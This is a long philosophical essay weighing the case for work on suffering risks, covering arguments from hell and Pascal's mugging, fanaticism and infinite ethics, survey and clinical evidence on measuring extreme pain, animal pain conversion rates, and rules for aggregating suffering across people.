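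Sampson argues that hell would be worse than any secular catastrophe. Nuclear war or a hostile AI can do only finite harm, because the universe must eventually end, whereas the badness of hell is either infinite or forever increasing. If hell is also about as likely as the dangers longtermists usually consider, they have two consistent options. They can fund efforts to keep people out of hell, such as missionary work, or they can drop every cause with a similar or lower expected value, which would be most or all of them.

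For comparison he lists some well-known estimates of the chance of an existential catastrophe within the next hundred years:

| Danger | Estimated chance |
|---|---|
| AI that doesn't share human aims | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemic | 1 in 30 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Supervolcano | 1 in 10,000 |
| Asteroid or comet | 1 in 1,000,000 |

Sampson doesn't estimate the probability that hell exists, but appeals to the standard arguments for God's existence, the millions of people who report religious experiences, and the 57% of humanity who are Christians or Muslims. In a 2020 survey, 18.83% of professional philosophers accepted or leaned towards theism. Supposing that a third of them believe in hell, he reckons that about 6% of professional philosophers do, and he counts philosophers among the most sceptical people on the planet. Among specialists in the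 philosophy of religion, 77.77% were theists. He asks what could justify near-certainty that all these people are wrong, since philosophical arguments almost never justify near-certainty about anything.

Critics of Pascal's wager object that nobody can believe at will, or that God would not reward people who believe for the sake of the prize. These objections don't apply to this argument, because Sampson asks people to spend money, not to believe. The argument also applies to annihilationists, who think that the damned cease to exist, unless they are certain of their view. Sampson adds that even annihilation would deprive each person of infinite value. But that loss would be missed happiness rather than suffering, so this reply makes hell much more like extinction.

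### Many gods

If several religions offer infinite rewards and threaten infinite punishments, comparing their expected values doesn't show which to support. Sampson responds by comparing two lottery tickets, one with a 1 in 10,000 chance of infinite bliss and the other with a 1 in 3 chance. Both have infinite expected value, yet nobody would be indifferent between them, so he concludes that when the prizes are equal one should choose the likelier. This is sensible, but it is an extra rule, because expected value alone ranks the tickets equally. It also fits poorly with his advice to divide money among religions in proportion to their probabilities. Someone who can buy the better ticket has no reason to spend part of the money on the worse one, unless the first donations to each religion do more good than later ones.

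The tickets also leave out the possibility of doing harm. When AgentMa (2025) posted Sampson's summary of the paper on the Effective Altruism Forum, Cody Fenwick replied that some religions teach that people go to hell for believing in another one. So a missionary for the wrong faith could put more people in hell. Fenwick sees no reliable way to tell which faith is wrong, and concludes that the problem is intractable even if hell is fairly likely.

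Ozzie Gooen, another commenter on AgentMa's post, imagines a more extreme religion in which, for every sinner, an infinite number of people go to hell, all altered so that they can feel more pain. Nobody believes in this religion, but its probability isn't zero. If larger stakes always take priority, missionaries should preach it instead of Christianity or Islam. Gooen takes this absurd conclusion as a sign that the reasoning has gone wrong somewhere, and is suspicious of people who follow the reasoning only as far as a religion they already liked.

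### How likely hell would have to be

Most of the critics dispute the probability that hell exists. Fenwick points out that even if philosophers are unusually sceptical on average, the 6% who believe in hell may be as credulous as anyone else. He adds that ancient texts are poor evidence about the cosmos, that threats of hell look like stories people would invent to control others, and that many religious people reject them. He considers hell less probable than every natural disaster on the list, including asteroids, which are known to exist. Another reader of Sampson's summary says that there are philosophical arguments for God but none for hell, and that many people's belief in hell is evidence only about human psychology.

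The critics are right that belief in hell is weak evidence for hell, because people would probably tell such stories whether or not they were true. But a low probability doesn't resolve the dilemma for anyone who ranks dangers by expected value alone, because one chance in a trillion of an infinite evil is still infinitely bad in expectation. Fenwick rejects the argument on the grounds that the odds are "pascalian", so he needs a rule that allows people to disregard tiny chances, however much is at stake.

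Sampson discusses such a rule in connection with Pascal's mugging, a story by Nick Bostrom. An unarmed mugger persuades Pascal to hand over his wallet for the promise of an astronomically large reward. Pascal thinks the man is almost certainly lying, but the reward is so large that the expected value of paying is positive. Sampson argues that if people may ignore vanishingly small chances, that doesn't let them ignore hell, because its probability isn't vanishingly small. If they should pay the mugger, they should pay the missionaries too. In either case, he says, they have to treat hell and the usual catastrophes alike.

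The claim that people must treat hell and nuclear war alike is too strong. Someone who ignores chances below one in a million, and who puts hell at one in a billion and nuclear war at one in a thousand, can consistently worry about nuclear war but not hell. Sampson's dilemma applies only to people who share his estimate of the probability, or who take every chance into account, however small. It also leaves out tractability, since money might reduce only one of two equally likely dangers.

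### The price of ignoring tiny chances

Refusing to ignore any chance, however tiny, leads to *fanaticism*. Wilkinson defines this as the view that for any probability *ε* above zero and any finite value *v*, there is some value *V* so large that a chance *ε* of getting *V*, and nothing otherwise, is better than getting *v* for certain. In *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, Russell (2021) gives the counterpart for disasters, that for every bad outcome, some tiny chance of an extreme disaster is even worse.

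Wilkinson illustrates this with a choice between two charities. A gift of $2,000 to one will certainly save a person from malaria. The other does research on Dyson's idea of endless computation, and the same gift to it has a minute chance of bringing infinitely many blissful lives into existence. Even if that chance is 1 in 10^100, the research has the higher expected value. Tiny chances can also dominate when the stakes are finite. A 1 in 10^20 chance of sparing 10^25 beings from torment has the same expected value as sparing 100,000 beings for certain, although a donor who takes that chance will almost certainly achieve nothing.

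Most people find this absurd, but it is hard to avoid. Beckstead and Thomas, in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show that every theory about risky choices has one of three unattractive features. It may be *reckless*, recommending that people give up any sure thing for an arbitrarily tiny chance of something enormous. It may be *timid*, permitting people to pass up an arbitrarily large gain to avoid a tiny increase in risk. Or it may deny transitivity, the principle that if A is better than B and B is better than C, A is better than C.

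A 99.9% chance of ten years of torment seems worse than one year for certain, since the victim gains only a 0.1% chance of escape. A hundred years at 99.9% of that probability seems worse again, and the pattern can continue, with each step multiplying the duration by ten and slightly lowering the chance. After 20,000 steps, the chance of any torment is about two in a billion. Anyone who accepts every step, and accepts that "worse than" is transitive, has to say that this tiny chance of vastly longer torment is worse than a certain year of it. Anyone who accepts transitivity but rejects that conclusion has to say that, at some step, a tiny reduction in risk makes up for ten times as much suffering.

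The physical limit on duration helps a little. If nothing can last longer than 10^100 years, this chain stops after a hundred steps, when the chance of torment is still about 90%. But many people would also accept steps that each halved the chance, and a hundred of those would reduce it to about one in 10^30.

Philosophers and economists who reject fanaticism have mostly tried one of two methods. The simpler is to treat chances below some threshold as zero. But any threshold looks arbitrary, and small risks can add up. If there are ten thousand independent dangers, each with a chance of one in ten million, a threshold of one in a million excludes them all, even though the chance that at least one occurs is about one in a thousand.

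The other method keeps all the probabilities but caps value, so that additional suffering counts for less and less as the total grows. Suppose the badness of a world with total suffering *S* is *S* / (1 + *S*), which never exceeds 1. Adding one unit of suffering to a world with none then makes it worse by 0.5. If the world has already contained nine units, the same addition makes it worse by only about 0.009, which is 55 times less. Under this method, if historians discovered that the ancient Egyptians had suffered far more than anyone thought, preventing torment by AI would matter less, even though the Egyptians' suffering seems irrelevant to it.

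Wilkinson counts such dependence on remote events among the problems with rejecting fanaticism. People who reject it may also have to prefer one option while knowing that they would prefer the other whatever they learned. And they may have to either reverse a ranking when only the scale of the stakes changes or let an absurdly small difference in probability decide it. He thinks these problems are worse than fanaticism itself. He also argues that intuitions about small chances are unreliable. Jurors, for instance, are as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a false-positive rate of 1 in 100 as on evidence with a rate of 1 in 1,000,000. This is a good reason to distrust quick judgments, but it doesn't show whether they give a chance of 1 in 10^100 too much weight or too little. Experience shows that ignoring 1% risks kills people, but we have no comparable experience with outcomes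 so unlikely that no one could ever observe them.

Russell examines two of the arguments for fanaticism, one from dependence on distant times and places and the other from what people would think if they learned more. He finds neither persuasive, and argues that the general principles behind them are inconsistent with fanaticism. Because the theory is so unsettled, any argument for or against s-risk work is weak if it depends on whether fanaticism is true.

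Hiller and Hasan (2023), in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, offer a way to keep using expected value and still refuse the mugger. They compare him to one god among many. He has drawn attention to one enormous reward, but keeping the wallet might bring others just as large and improbable. If they balance, Pascal can ignore them all. The same reasoning would remove the case for an s-risk project whose only merit was a tiny chance of success, as long as it had an equal chance of backfiring. One commenter on AgentMa's post describes how a project could backfire. Opposing a terrible idea can bring it to the attention of people who had never considered it, and make some of them like it. If there is real evidence that a project makes torment less likely, the chances no longer balance and this reply fails.

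### When the stakes are infinite

Expected value can rank options when the stakes are finite, even if fanaticism leads to odd choices, but it often gives no ranking when the stakes are infinite. Any positive probability multiplied by infinity is still infinity, so a 1 in 2 chance of hell and a 1 in 10^100 chance have the same expected badness. Likewise, going to the pub has the same infinite expected value as going to church, because a person might meet a missionary there and be saved. If a choice carries some chance of infinite bliss and some chance of infinite torment, its expected value is infinity minus infinity, which is undefined.

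The problem also affects ordinary choices if the universe is infinite. Bostrom's *Infinite Ethics* (2011) explains that if there are already infinitely many happy and unhappy beings, rescuing one leaves the totals of happiness and suffering unchanged, so an ethics based on those totals implies that the rescue makes no difference. The problem is especially severe for David Lewis, who believed that every possible world is as real as our own. Gasparov remarks that the reality Lewis believed in contains every possible torture, and so more suffering than the Christian hell he objected to.

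Counting only the difference that an act makes is a natural repair, and it works for a single rescue. But it conflicts with a strict form of impartiality, an attractive idea that Joe Carlsmith discusses in the essay *On Infinite Ethics* (2022). On this view, it doesn't matter who is in which place. Suppose infinitely many people are in torment and infinitely many are well, and then one of the tormented recovers while nobody else is affected. Surely the world is now better. Yet it still has infinitely many people of each kind, and swapping people's places can turn the old world exactly into the new one, so strict impartiality implies that the two worlds are equally good. We therefore have to give up either this form of impartiality or the view that helping one person without making anyone else worse off is an improvement.

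These puzzles don't make a million years of torture any less terrible, but calling it infinitely bad would weaken the case for preventing it, because infinities can't be compared in the way that choosing between risks requires. The same puzzles arise for happiness, so they give no reason to treat suffering as special. Wilkinson's charity was pursuing infinite bliss. If minds could run for ever, survival might lead to endless happiness as well as endless torment, so preventing extinction would have infinite stakes too.

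Very large finite stakes don't single out one cause either. Riedener writes in *Existential risks from a Thomist Christian perspective* that a standard utilitarian should regard cutting extinction risk by one millionth of a percentage point as equivalent to saving about a billion lives. The essay *What You Need to Refute Arguments With Astronomical Stakes* groups hell with longtermism and the argument that abortion is mass killing. People who accept such arguments whenever the stakes are large enough will have several causes competing for the same money.

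### Whether s-risks are likely enough to take seriously

Defenders of s-risk work can avoid most of these difficulties if the chance of vast suffering isn't tiny. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Non-Negligible* accepts that ignoring extremely unlikely outcomes may be the only sane way to act, but gives four reasons why s-risks aren't that unlikely. Vast suffering could come about in many separate ways, including factory farming on a cosmic scale, lasting tyranny, and conscious software that can't speak up for itself. Cruelty, indifference and nature have all produced mass suffering before. Technology keeps creating new ways to cause harm, and future populations may be enormous.

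The point about separate routes is arithmetically correct, since ten independent routes with a chance of 1 in 1,000 each give a total chance of about 1 in 100. But ten routes at 1 in a billion give only 1 in 100 million, so having many routes doesn't make the total large unless some of them are fairly likely to begin with. The routes also aren't fully independent. Several need a civilisation that spreads far beyond Earth, and several need software that can suffer. If either is impossible, all the routes that need it are ruled out together.

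Familiar causes of suffering are better evidence of risk than hell or the mugger's promise. Factory farming shows that people will tolerate suffering on a huge scale when it saves money and is out of sight, and we can imagine them doing it again, with more animals or with software, without a strange theory of the universe. This supports the weaker meaning of "s-risk", a future with more suffering than all of history, more than it supports the stronger one, a future worse than extinction. Large populations support the stronger one even less, because they multiply happy lives as well as miserable ones.

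The Center for Reducing Suffering gives no figure for the probability of vast suffering, and says that nobody can calculate a precise one. Even a good estimate wouldn't be enough for a donor, whose decision also depends on the chance that the money changes the outcome. That chance can be minute even when the danger itself is quite likely. For example, a project might have only one chance in a quadrillion of preventing vast suffering, even if the risk of that suffering is 1%.

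That shouldn't worry defenders of s-risk work too much, because many ordinary efforts almost never make a difference. A single vote, for example, hardly ever decides an election. Kokotajlo (2018), in *Tiny probabilities of vast utilities*, observes that it is hard to find a rule that would rule out mainstream longtermist projects without also ruling out seatbelts, voting and safer nuclear reactors. The same argument applies to s-risk projects if their chances of success are comparable, which defenders have to show for each project. Kokotajlo also thinks it would be naive to put preventing extinction ahead of everything else if the chance of success were one in a quadrillion, and the same applies to preventing torment.

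The Center for Reducing Suffering asks only for "proportional moral weight" and says that s-risks need not eclipse every other concern. Its argument can't support a stronger conclusion, because if s-risks are likely enough to avoid the Pascal's mugging objection, extinction caused by AI presumably is too. Sampson quotes estimates of a 1 in 10 chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe, a category that includes extinction, within the next hundred years.

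## How to measure the badness of extreme and prolonged suffering

Nobody can weigh a terrible future by its probability without some estimate of how terrible it is. Such an estimate needs a number for how intense the suffering is, another for how long it lasts, and a rule for combining the two. *Universal Suffering Units (USU)* (2025) proposes rating suffering from 0 to 10 at each moment, raising the rating *I* to a power *p*, multiplying by the time Δ*t* it lasts, and adding up the results:

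suffering = *k* × Σ *I*^*p* Δ*t*.

The constant *k* only sets the unit, so that a typical bout of kidney-stone pain counts as 1. The exponent *p* matters far more. If *p* is 1, an hour rated 10 is as bad as ten hours rated 1. If *p* is 2, it is as bad as a hundred such hours, and if *p* is 4, ten thousand. The preferred exponent in the proposal gives high ratings only modestly more weight, but the formula would work just as well with any other.

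Measuring the intensity of suffering is separate from giving extreme suffering extra weight. Someone who counts an hour of burning as a thousand hours of toothache may mean that burning feels a thousand times worse, or that it feels a hundred times worse and each unit of such suffering deserves ten times the priority. If they mean only that it feels worse, they need a better scale of intensity, and adding extra weight would count the same intensity twice.

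### Trading time for relief

Health economists measure how bad an illness is by asking how much life people would give up to avoid it. In a standard *time trade-off*, someone imagines ten years of illness and says how many years of full health would be just as good. If the answer is six, the illness has a value of 0.6 on a scale where full health is 1 and death is 0.

For states that seem worse than death, interviewers change the question. The choice is now between dying at once and living *t* years with the illness followed by 10 − *t* years of full health. If the two seem equally good, the value *u* of the illness satisfies *t* × *u* + (10 − *t*) = 0, so

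*u* = −(10 − *t*) / *t*.

On a scale where full health is 1 and death is 0, someone who would accept five years of illness to get five healthy years values the illness at −1. Someone who would accept only three months of illness to get nine years and nine months of health values it at −39. In the best-known British study, published by Paul Dolan in 1997 and based on about 3,000 interviews, such large negative values would have outweighed everyone else's answers, so the researchers rescaled them to stop at −1. The worst state on the questionnaire, which combined extreme pain, severe anxiety and confinement to bed, then came out at −0.594, which means a year in it cancels about seven months of full health. But the researchers chose the limit of −1, and most respondents were imagining the state rather than remembering it, so the figure is weak evidence of how bad the worst suffering is.

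Patients know more about their own pain, but their answers also depend on how researchers ask. Lai and colleagues found in 2005 that people with low back pain treated severe pain as about twelve times as bad as mild pain. In a 2014 study of chronic pain, Wetherington and colleagues found that severe pain was 6.5 times as bad as mild pain when patients answered on paper, but only 1.7 times as bad when an interviewer asked them face to face. Long-term pain makes people lose jobs and friendships, so patients may have been trading years of life to get those back as well as to end the pain.

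Labour pain is short enough to avoid that problem. Carvalho and colleagues (2014) asked women, before and after giving birth, to choose between pains of different strength and length. The women preferred two hours at 5 out of 10 to one hour at 10, and eighteen hours at 1 to two hours at 9. Rating multiplied by time is the same within each pair, so the women thought strong pain was worse than its rating suggests, or long pain was less bad than its length suggests. The study can't show which, because the options in every choice differed in both strength and length.

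Pain barely affects the disability weights that governments and charities use most often. The *GBDS 2010 Disability Weights*, a table from a worldwide study of disease, rates conditions from 0 (full health) to 1 (as bad as death). It scores the last stage of a terminal illness at 0.508 with medication and 0.519 without it. By these numbers, dying without painkillers is about 2% worse than dying with them. But the weights measure loss of health, of which pain is only a part, so they shouldn't be read as a judgment that the pain is minor.

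Money is another possible measure. Lancaster University's *How much does it hurt?* describes a 2025 study in which more than 300 volunteers felt mildly painful stimuli, then either rated them or named the payment they would want to feel them again. The payments were more reliable than the ratings. But nobody could ethically run the experiment with extreme pain, and by definition a person in extreme suffering would pay almost anything to end it, so the amount would mostly reflect how much money they had.

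### Ratings from people in severe pain

Cluster headache causes attacks of pain behind one eye that usually last between fifteen minutes and three hours. *Cluster headache is one of the most intensely painful human conditions* (Burish et al., 2021) reports an online survey in which 1,604 patients rated the pain of their attacks from 0 to 10, along with any other painful conditions they had experienced. The attacks averaged 9.7, well above labour pain at 7.2, pancreatitis at 7.0 and kidney stones at 6.9. Because the same people rated several pains, the ranking doesn't depend on different people using the scale in the same way.

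The ratings probably understate how much worse cluster headaches are than labour. They make a cluster headache only a third worse, but 72% of the patients gave their attacks the maximum score, and someone who has rated childbirth a 7 can't rate another pain above 10, however much worse it is. According to a 2025 clinical guideline, *Non‐Invasive Vagus Nerve Stimulation in Cluster Headache*, the attacks drive 55% of patients to consider suicide, which is hard to reconcile with pain only a third worse than something many women choose to go through again.

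Memory may also push the ratings up. *Quantifying the Global Burden of Extreme Pain from Cluster Headaches* (Parra, 2024) compares them with studies in which patients kept diaries. In the largest, 57 patients recorded 500 attacks, and the median rating was 7.0 for untreated attacks and 7.3 for treated ones. In another, 42 patients each described one "typical" attack and 69% rated it 9 or above, but people asked about a typical attack may well think of a memorable one.

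Parra combines such data into a model of all cluster headaches worldwide and estimates that patients spend about 74,000 person-years in pain each year, of which 13,600, or about five million days, are at 9 or above. Migraine is milder but far more common. Parra finds that pain at 10 would have to count about ten thousand times as much as pain at 1 for cluster headaches to be the larger problem overall. This figure relies on an illustrative guess about how intense migraines are, and it is not evidence that pain at 10 should count that much. The count of days in extreme pain needs no such weight, so it is more useful to people who prioritize only extreme suffering.

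*How to quantify global human suffering?*, by the Organisation for the Prevention of Intense Suffering (OPIS), shows that suffering is broader than pain. Between September 2024 and March 2025, OPIS surveyed 485 people and asked them to choose up to three of the worst sources of suffering in their lives. Of the 123 who had experienced abuse by their parents, 35 chose it. None of the 160 who had suffered burns chose burns, and none of the 30 who had been stung by a bullet ant or something similar chose the sting. Burns and stings can be agonising, but respondents may have been thinking of how long the suffering lasted or how it affected their lives.

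The durations in this survey are less believable. People who chose cluster headaches remembered an average of 112 days a year of suffering at 9 or above. In Parra's model, even untreated patients with the chronic form spend only 596 hours a year, or about 25 days, in cluster headache pain of any strength. Some respondents probably counted every day with an attack as a whole day, and others may have included the dread between attacks. OPIS accepts that the durations are almost certainly too long. It also recruited partly through patient groups, which attract people with severe cases.

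### The case for a logarithmic scale

If a pain rated 10 is much more than twice as bad as one rated 5, the scale may be roughly logarithmic, like the decibel scale for sound, where each step up multiplies the intensity by the same factor. Some pain scales work this way by design. Patients who use the KIP scale for cluster headaches treat a 10 as ten times as bad as a 5. Justin Schmidt, an entomologist who let insects sting him, thought one bullet ant sting was as painful as ten harvester ant stings or a hundred honey bee stings.

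Gómez-Emilsson and Percy (2023), in *The heavy-tailed valence hypothesis*, argue that human pleasure and pain both span a factor of at least a hundred, and that experiences near the top of the range are common enough to matter for policy. In 2019 they paid people on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to describe the most painful and second most painful experiences they could remember, and to say how many times worse the first was. After they removed likely bots, 97 people remained, of whom 77 gave clear answers about pain. The median ratio was 2, the mean was 5.6 and the highest was 50.

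A ratio of 2 between the two worst pains suggests a wide range overall, because seven doublings make a factor of 128. The same people also rated both pains from 0 to 10, and for 86% of them the ratio between the ratings was smaller than the ratio they had stated. A typical respondent might rate the two pains 9.6 and 8, a ratio of 1.2, but call the first twice as bad. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy suspect that people use the scale evenly up to about 8 and fit everything worse into the last two points.

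The argument is weak where it generalises from the top two memories to the whole range. Mild pains are far more common than terrible ones, so neighbouring memories lower down the list are probably much closer together than the top two. Smaller steps could still produce a large range, since 26 steps of 1.2 times each also multiply to more than a hundred, but the survey didn't measure how many steps there were. Respondents may also have meant "twice as bad" figuratively. In simulations, a heavy-tailed distribution matched the answers better than a bell curve, but many other curves might match them too.

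A sceptic can object that the units of pain are arbitrary, just as a table spans more units in millimetres than in metres without being any longer. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy reply with a thought experiment in which someone's pain rises very slowly from nothing and the person reports each increase they notice. The number of increases is then a fact about the person, whatever the units. This is a good answer to the charge that the numbers measure nothing real, but counting noticeable steps may not measure badness. If people notice a pain getting worse only when it rises by 10%, a hundredfold increase takes 49 steps. The count doesn't settle whether the last step adds as much badness as the first or about a hundred times as much.

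Evolution gives some reason to expect a narrower range. Intense sensations presumably use energy, so natural selection should have made pain just strong enough to get an animal to act. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy answer that an animal needs spare capacity for the rare occasions when many bad things happen at once. Both arguments are plausible, but we can't estimate the range from either. Their survey is reasonable evidence that the ordinary scale understates the worst pains, but it doesn't show by how much.

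### Converting one pain into another

Animals can't fill in questionnaires, so researchers who compare their suffering rely on behaviour. Welfare Footprint is a project that estimates how long farm animals spend in pain, and its *Pain Intensity Categories* describes four levels of pain. *Annoying* pain is only a discomfort. *Hurtful* pain makes it harder for an animal to focus, but the animal can still do basic tasks. *Disabling* pain is continuously distressing and prevents most forms of enjoyment. An animal in *excruciating* pain may scream, shake or run into danger, and cannot hide what it feels.

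The project's researchers report the hours at each level separately and don't recommend any rate for converting between them. Others who need a single total have proposed their own rates. In 2022, Saulius Šimčikas, an animal-welfare researcher, treated an hour of disabling pain as equal to 100 hours of annoying pain or 0.2 hours of excruciating pain, which makes excruciating pain 500 times as bad as annoying pain. A researcher at the think tank Rethink Priorities compared the four levels with published weights for human diseases and equated a year of annoying pain with losing 0.01 to 0.02 years of healthy life, and a year of excruciating pain with losing 60 to 150. The midpoints of these ranges make excruciating pain 7,000 times as bad as annoying pain. To illustrate the uncertainty, the project's own researchers have let disabling pain be 100 to 1,000 times as bad as annoying pain, and excruciating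 pain 10 to 1,000 times as bad as disabling pain, so excruciating pain could be up to a million times as bad as annoying pain.

An hour of excruciating pain is then as bad as the following amounts of annoying pain:

| Rate | Hours of annoying pain | Equivalent length |
|---|---|---|
| Šimčikas | 500 | 3 weeks |
| Rethink Priorities, midpoints | 7,000 | 10 months |
| Top of the project's illustration | 1,000,000 | 114 years |

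The highest answer is two thousand times the lowest. Averaging them doesn't help much, because the result depends on the type of average. The ordinary average is about 336,000 hours, while the geometric mean, which averages the orders of magnitude, is about 15,000. None of the three rates comes from asking people who have felt both kinds of pain. Even the Rethink Priorities rate, which looks the most empirical, is a judgment about how verbal descriptions of animal pain match descriptions of human diseases. Few of those diseases involve pain at every waking moment, so the comparison may understate how bad a full year of pain would be.

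A study of patients shows how easily such a ratio can change. In 1980 Wallenstein and colleagues asked people with cancer or pain after surgery about eight grades of pain, from none to excruciating, and fitted power curves to the answers. The exponents were 2.14 for cancer pain and 2.99 for pain after surgery. If the lowest grade counts as mild pain, excruciating pain is 86 times as bad on the cancer curve and 501 times as bad on the surgery curve. If mild pain means the third grade, "weak", the ratios fall to 8 and 19. Each grade's number was its place in the list, so adding or removing a word would also have changed the result.

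Some decisions don't depend on the exact rate. Welfare Footprint's researchers estimate that a chicken stunned with weak electrical settings at slaughter spends about 70 seconds in excruciating pain, while lameness causes the average fast-growing chicken about 54 hours of disabling pain. Excruciating pain would have to be roughly 2,800 times as bad as disabling pain for the slaughter to be worse. The top of their illustrated range is 1,000, so lameness is worse at all three rates in the table. Before arguing about how bad torment is, someone comparing two AI risk projects could likewise work out what rate would change the choice, then ask whether anyone has a good reason to believe in a rate that high or that low.

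### Whether length matters less than it seems

In 1996 Donald Redelmeier and Daniel Kahneman reported a study of 154 patients who had rated their pain every minute during a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel. The examinations lasted from a few minutes to more than an hour, but their length had almost no effect on how much pain patients later said they had felt. Those later ratings depended on how bad the pain had been at its worst moment and in the last few minutes. Kahneman called this the *peak-end rule*. *Mental effort and discomfort* reports a similar pattern for a tiring mental task, although average discomfort, unlike total discomfort, also helped to predict what people remembered.

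*Prolonging Medical Procedures to Exploit the Peak‐End Rule* describes an earlier experiment in which volunteers held one hand in painfully cold water at 14°C for sixty seconds. In another trial, they did the same and then kept the hand in for thirty more seconds while the water warmed to 15°C, which most still found painful. When they had to repeat one of the two trials, most chose the longer one. Redelmeier, Kahneman and Joel Katz later tested the effect of a less painful ending on 682 colonoscopy patients. For half of them, the doctor left the tip of the instrument in place for up to three extra minutes, which was uncomfortable but less painful than what came before. These patients remembered the whole examination as slightly less unpleasant than the other half did.

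The longer cold-water trial contains all the pain of the shorter one and then adds more, so it is worse even if volunteers remember it as less bad. If remembered badness were the real badness, a torturer could make an hour of torture less bad by following it with ten minutes of milder torture. More plausibly, the volunteers chose more pain because they remembered it wrongly, or because memory keeps only the parts that help people decide what to avoid. Bad memories can cause suffering of their own, but that suffering happens later and can be counted when it does. A mind that is never released from torment has no later time at which to misremember it, so the way people remember pain gives no reason to treat a thousand years of torment as if it were a day.

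The rule does make surveys less trustworthy. People who compare the worst experiences of their lives are probably comparing the worst moments, and may give little weight to how long the experiences lasted. Diaries avoid this problem, but people in the worst pain can't keep them.

Length could still matter less if people get used to suffering. Some evidence suggests that happiness drifts back towards its usual level after a major event, but Gómez-Emilsson and Percy note that researchers dispute this, and add that adaptation over time isn't evidence of how intense a feeling is now. Pain can also become harder to bear. *Hyperalgesia, Increased Temporal Summation and Impaired Inhibitory Mechanisms*, a 2024 study of 71 people, found that cluster headache patients were more sensitive to pressure than healthy people, and that repeated painful stimuli built up more strongly in them. This fits the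 idea that repeated pain sensitises the nervous system, but doesn't prove it. Sensitive people may be more likely to get the headaches, and patients with the chronic form were no more sensitive on most measures than those with the episodic form.

Hopelessness may matter even more. The 2025 guideline reports that suicidal thoughts and suicide attempts become more common the longer people have had cluster headaches. In the survey by Burish and colleagues, patients whose pain reached the maximum scored higher on a hopelessness questionnaire (24.5 against 21.1), although the pain might have caused the hopelessness or affected how they rated it. Most research on adaptation concerns people who can still look for treatment or hope to recover. A mind that cannot escape can do neither, and whoever controlled it might vary the torment to stop it from adapting.

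Over long periods, the total badness of suffering depends heavily on whether it fades, stays constant or grows. Suffering that halves every year never adds up to more than twice the badness of its first year, but a century of constant suffering is a hundred times as bad as its first year, and a century of suffering that grows by 1% a year is about 170 times as bad. We can't tell from existing studies which of these a century of inescapable torment would resemble, because no one has been through it. For creatures like us, I think constant badness is a fair starting point, since there is evidence of both adaptation and sensitisation.

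### Whether the worst suffering exceeds the best happiness

Many people feel that no pleasure is as good as torture is bad. In a 2017 discussion on LessWrong, one participant suggested that an s-risk could be "more than a million times worse" than extinction without being a million times less likely. The participant argued that pain alone is enough to make a life terrible, whereas a good human life needs things like friendship, freedom and achievement as well as pleasure, and is therefore harder to create. Another participant replied that being harder to create doesn't make the best lives less good. Providing things like friendship and freedom might also take very little energy or material.

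A third objection was to averaging ratios of suffering to happiness. Suppose there is a 75% chance that the worst suffering is a million times as bad as the best happiness is good, and a 25% chance that future minds could be so happy that the two are equal. Averaging the two ratios gives about 750,000. But if the worst suffering has a badness of a million in both cases, the best happiness has a value of 1 in the first and a million in the second, so its expected value is about 250,000. Expected suffering is then only about four times expected happiness.

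Both calculations use the same probabilities but hold different things fixed. The second is right if the uncertainty is about how happy minds could become, which was the objector's point. If the uncertainty is about how bad suffering is, happiness should stay fixed and the ratio is again about 750,000. The objector also guessed that s-risks were about a hundred times less likely than extinction and ten times harder to reduce. With those guesses, work on s-risks would be 750 times as valuable as work on extinction at the higher ratio, and 1/250 as valuable at the lower one.

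The evidence from human experience is limited. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy asked about pleasure as well as pain, and the median ratio between the best and second-best experiences was also 2. This suggests that pleasure and pain both have a wide range, but it doesn't put them on a common scale. Individual preferences also vary enormously. One LessWrong user said that three more hours of life would usually be worth an hour of the worst pain they had known, while a cluster headache patient quoted by Parra described being willing, during an attack, to "give everything, including your head, your own life, to make it stop". People who are comfortable may underrate agony because they can't recall it vividly, and people in agony may be unable to recall what makes life good.

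Evolution may explain why pain would be stronger than pleasure. An animal that misses a meal or a mate can usually try again, but one that ignores a predator may never reproduce, so natural selection would have favored unbearable pain from injury more than bliss from success. Some defenders of suffering-focused ethics also use evolution to argue that the wish to go on living is poor evidence that life is good. Animals that cling to life leave more offspring, so people would have this wish even if their lives contained more suffering than happiness. The objector on LessWrong answered that people's horror at intense suffering also comes from evolution, and is no better as a guide to what matters.

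This reply gives us less reason to trust anyone's judgments about trade-offs, such as how many happy years would make up for an hour of torture, because evolution shaped both sides of the comparison. Both experiences are still real, though. Evolution explains why burns are agonising, but a person who is burned still feels the agony, and the same is true of joy.

An exchange rate that held for humans might not hold for other minds. A shrimp may be incapable of excruciating pain, or a minute may seem longer to it than to a person. Human nerve cells need a short rest after each signal, which limits how strongly they can fire, and people in extreme pain sometimes faint. Conscious software, if possible, need not have either limit. Its designers might give it pains or joys far beyond any human's, or a narrow range of both. The evolutionary reason for pain to be stronger than pleasure would not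 apply to a mind that can be restored from a backup after every mistake.

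## How to add up suffering: plain sums, extra weight or a threshold

Suppose a relief worker can deliver only one load of painkillers. It can give an hour without pain to one person in agony, to each of three people with broken legs, or to each of 20,000 people with headaches. Suppose also that an hour of the agony has a badness of 10,000, an hour with a broken leg 4,000 and an hour of headache 1, although no survey has been able to establish such figures. Even with these numbers, the worker needs a rule for adding up badness across people to decide where the painkillers should go.

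### Four rules

A *plain sum* counts every unit of suffering equally, whoever bears it. If *s* is the badness of one person's suffering, then

total = Σ *s*.

The headaches add up to 20,000, the broken legs to 12,000 and the agony to 10,000, so the painkillers go to the people with headaches.

Extra weight multiplies each person's suffering by a factor *w* that grows with its severity:

total = Σ *w* × *s*.

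If the factor is 5 for the agony, 2 for a broken leg and 1 for a headache, the totals are 50,000, 24,000 and 20,000, and the person in agony comes first. With more than 50,000 headaches, the people with headaches would come first again. Philosophers called prioritarians also favour the worst off, but they usually mean people whose whole lives go badly. Their answer can be different, since someone in agony for an hour may have had a wonderful life.

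Lexical priority needs a threshold, say 9,000. The worker compares the suffering above the threshold and considers the rest only to break a tie, so the person in agony comes first, however many headaches there are.

*Limited aggregation* adds up only complaints serious enough to count against the gravest one. Suppose a complaint counts if it is at least a tenth as bad as the gravest. The headaches then don't count, but the broken legs do. Their total of 12,000 is more than the gravest complaint's 10,000, so the painkillers go to the people with broken legs.

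| Rule | Who gets the painkillers | With a billion headaches |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | People with headaches | People with headaches |
| Extra weight | Person in agony | People with headaches |
| Lexical priority | Person in agony | Person in agony |
| Limited aggregation | People with broken legs | People with broken legs |

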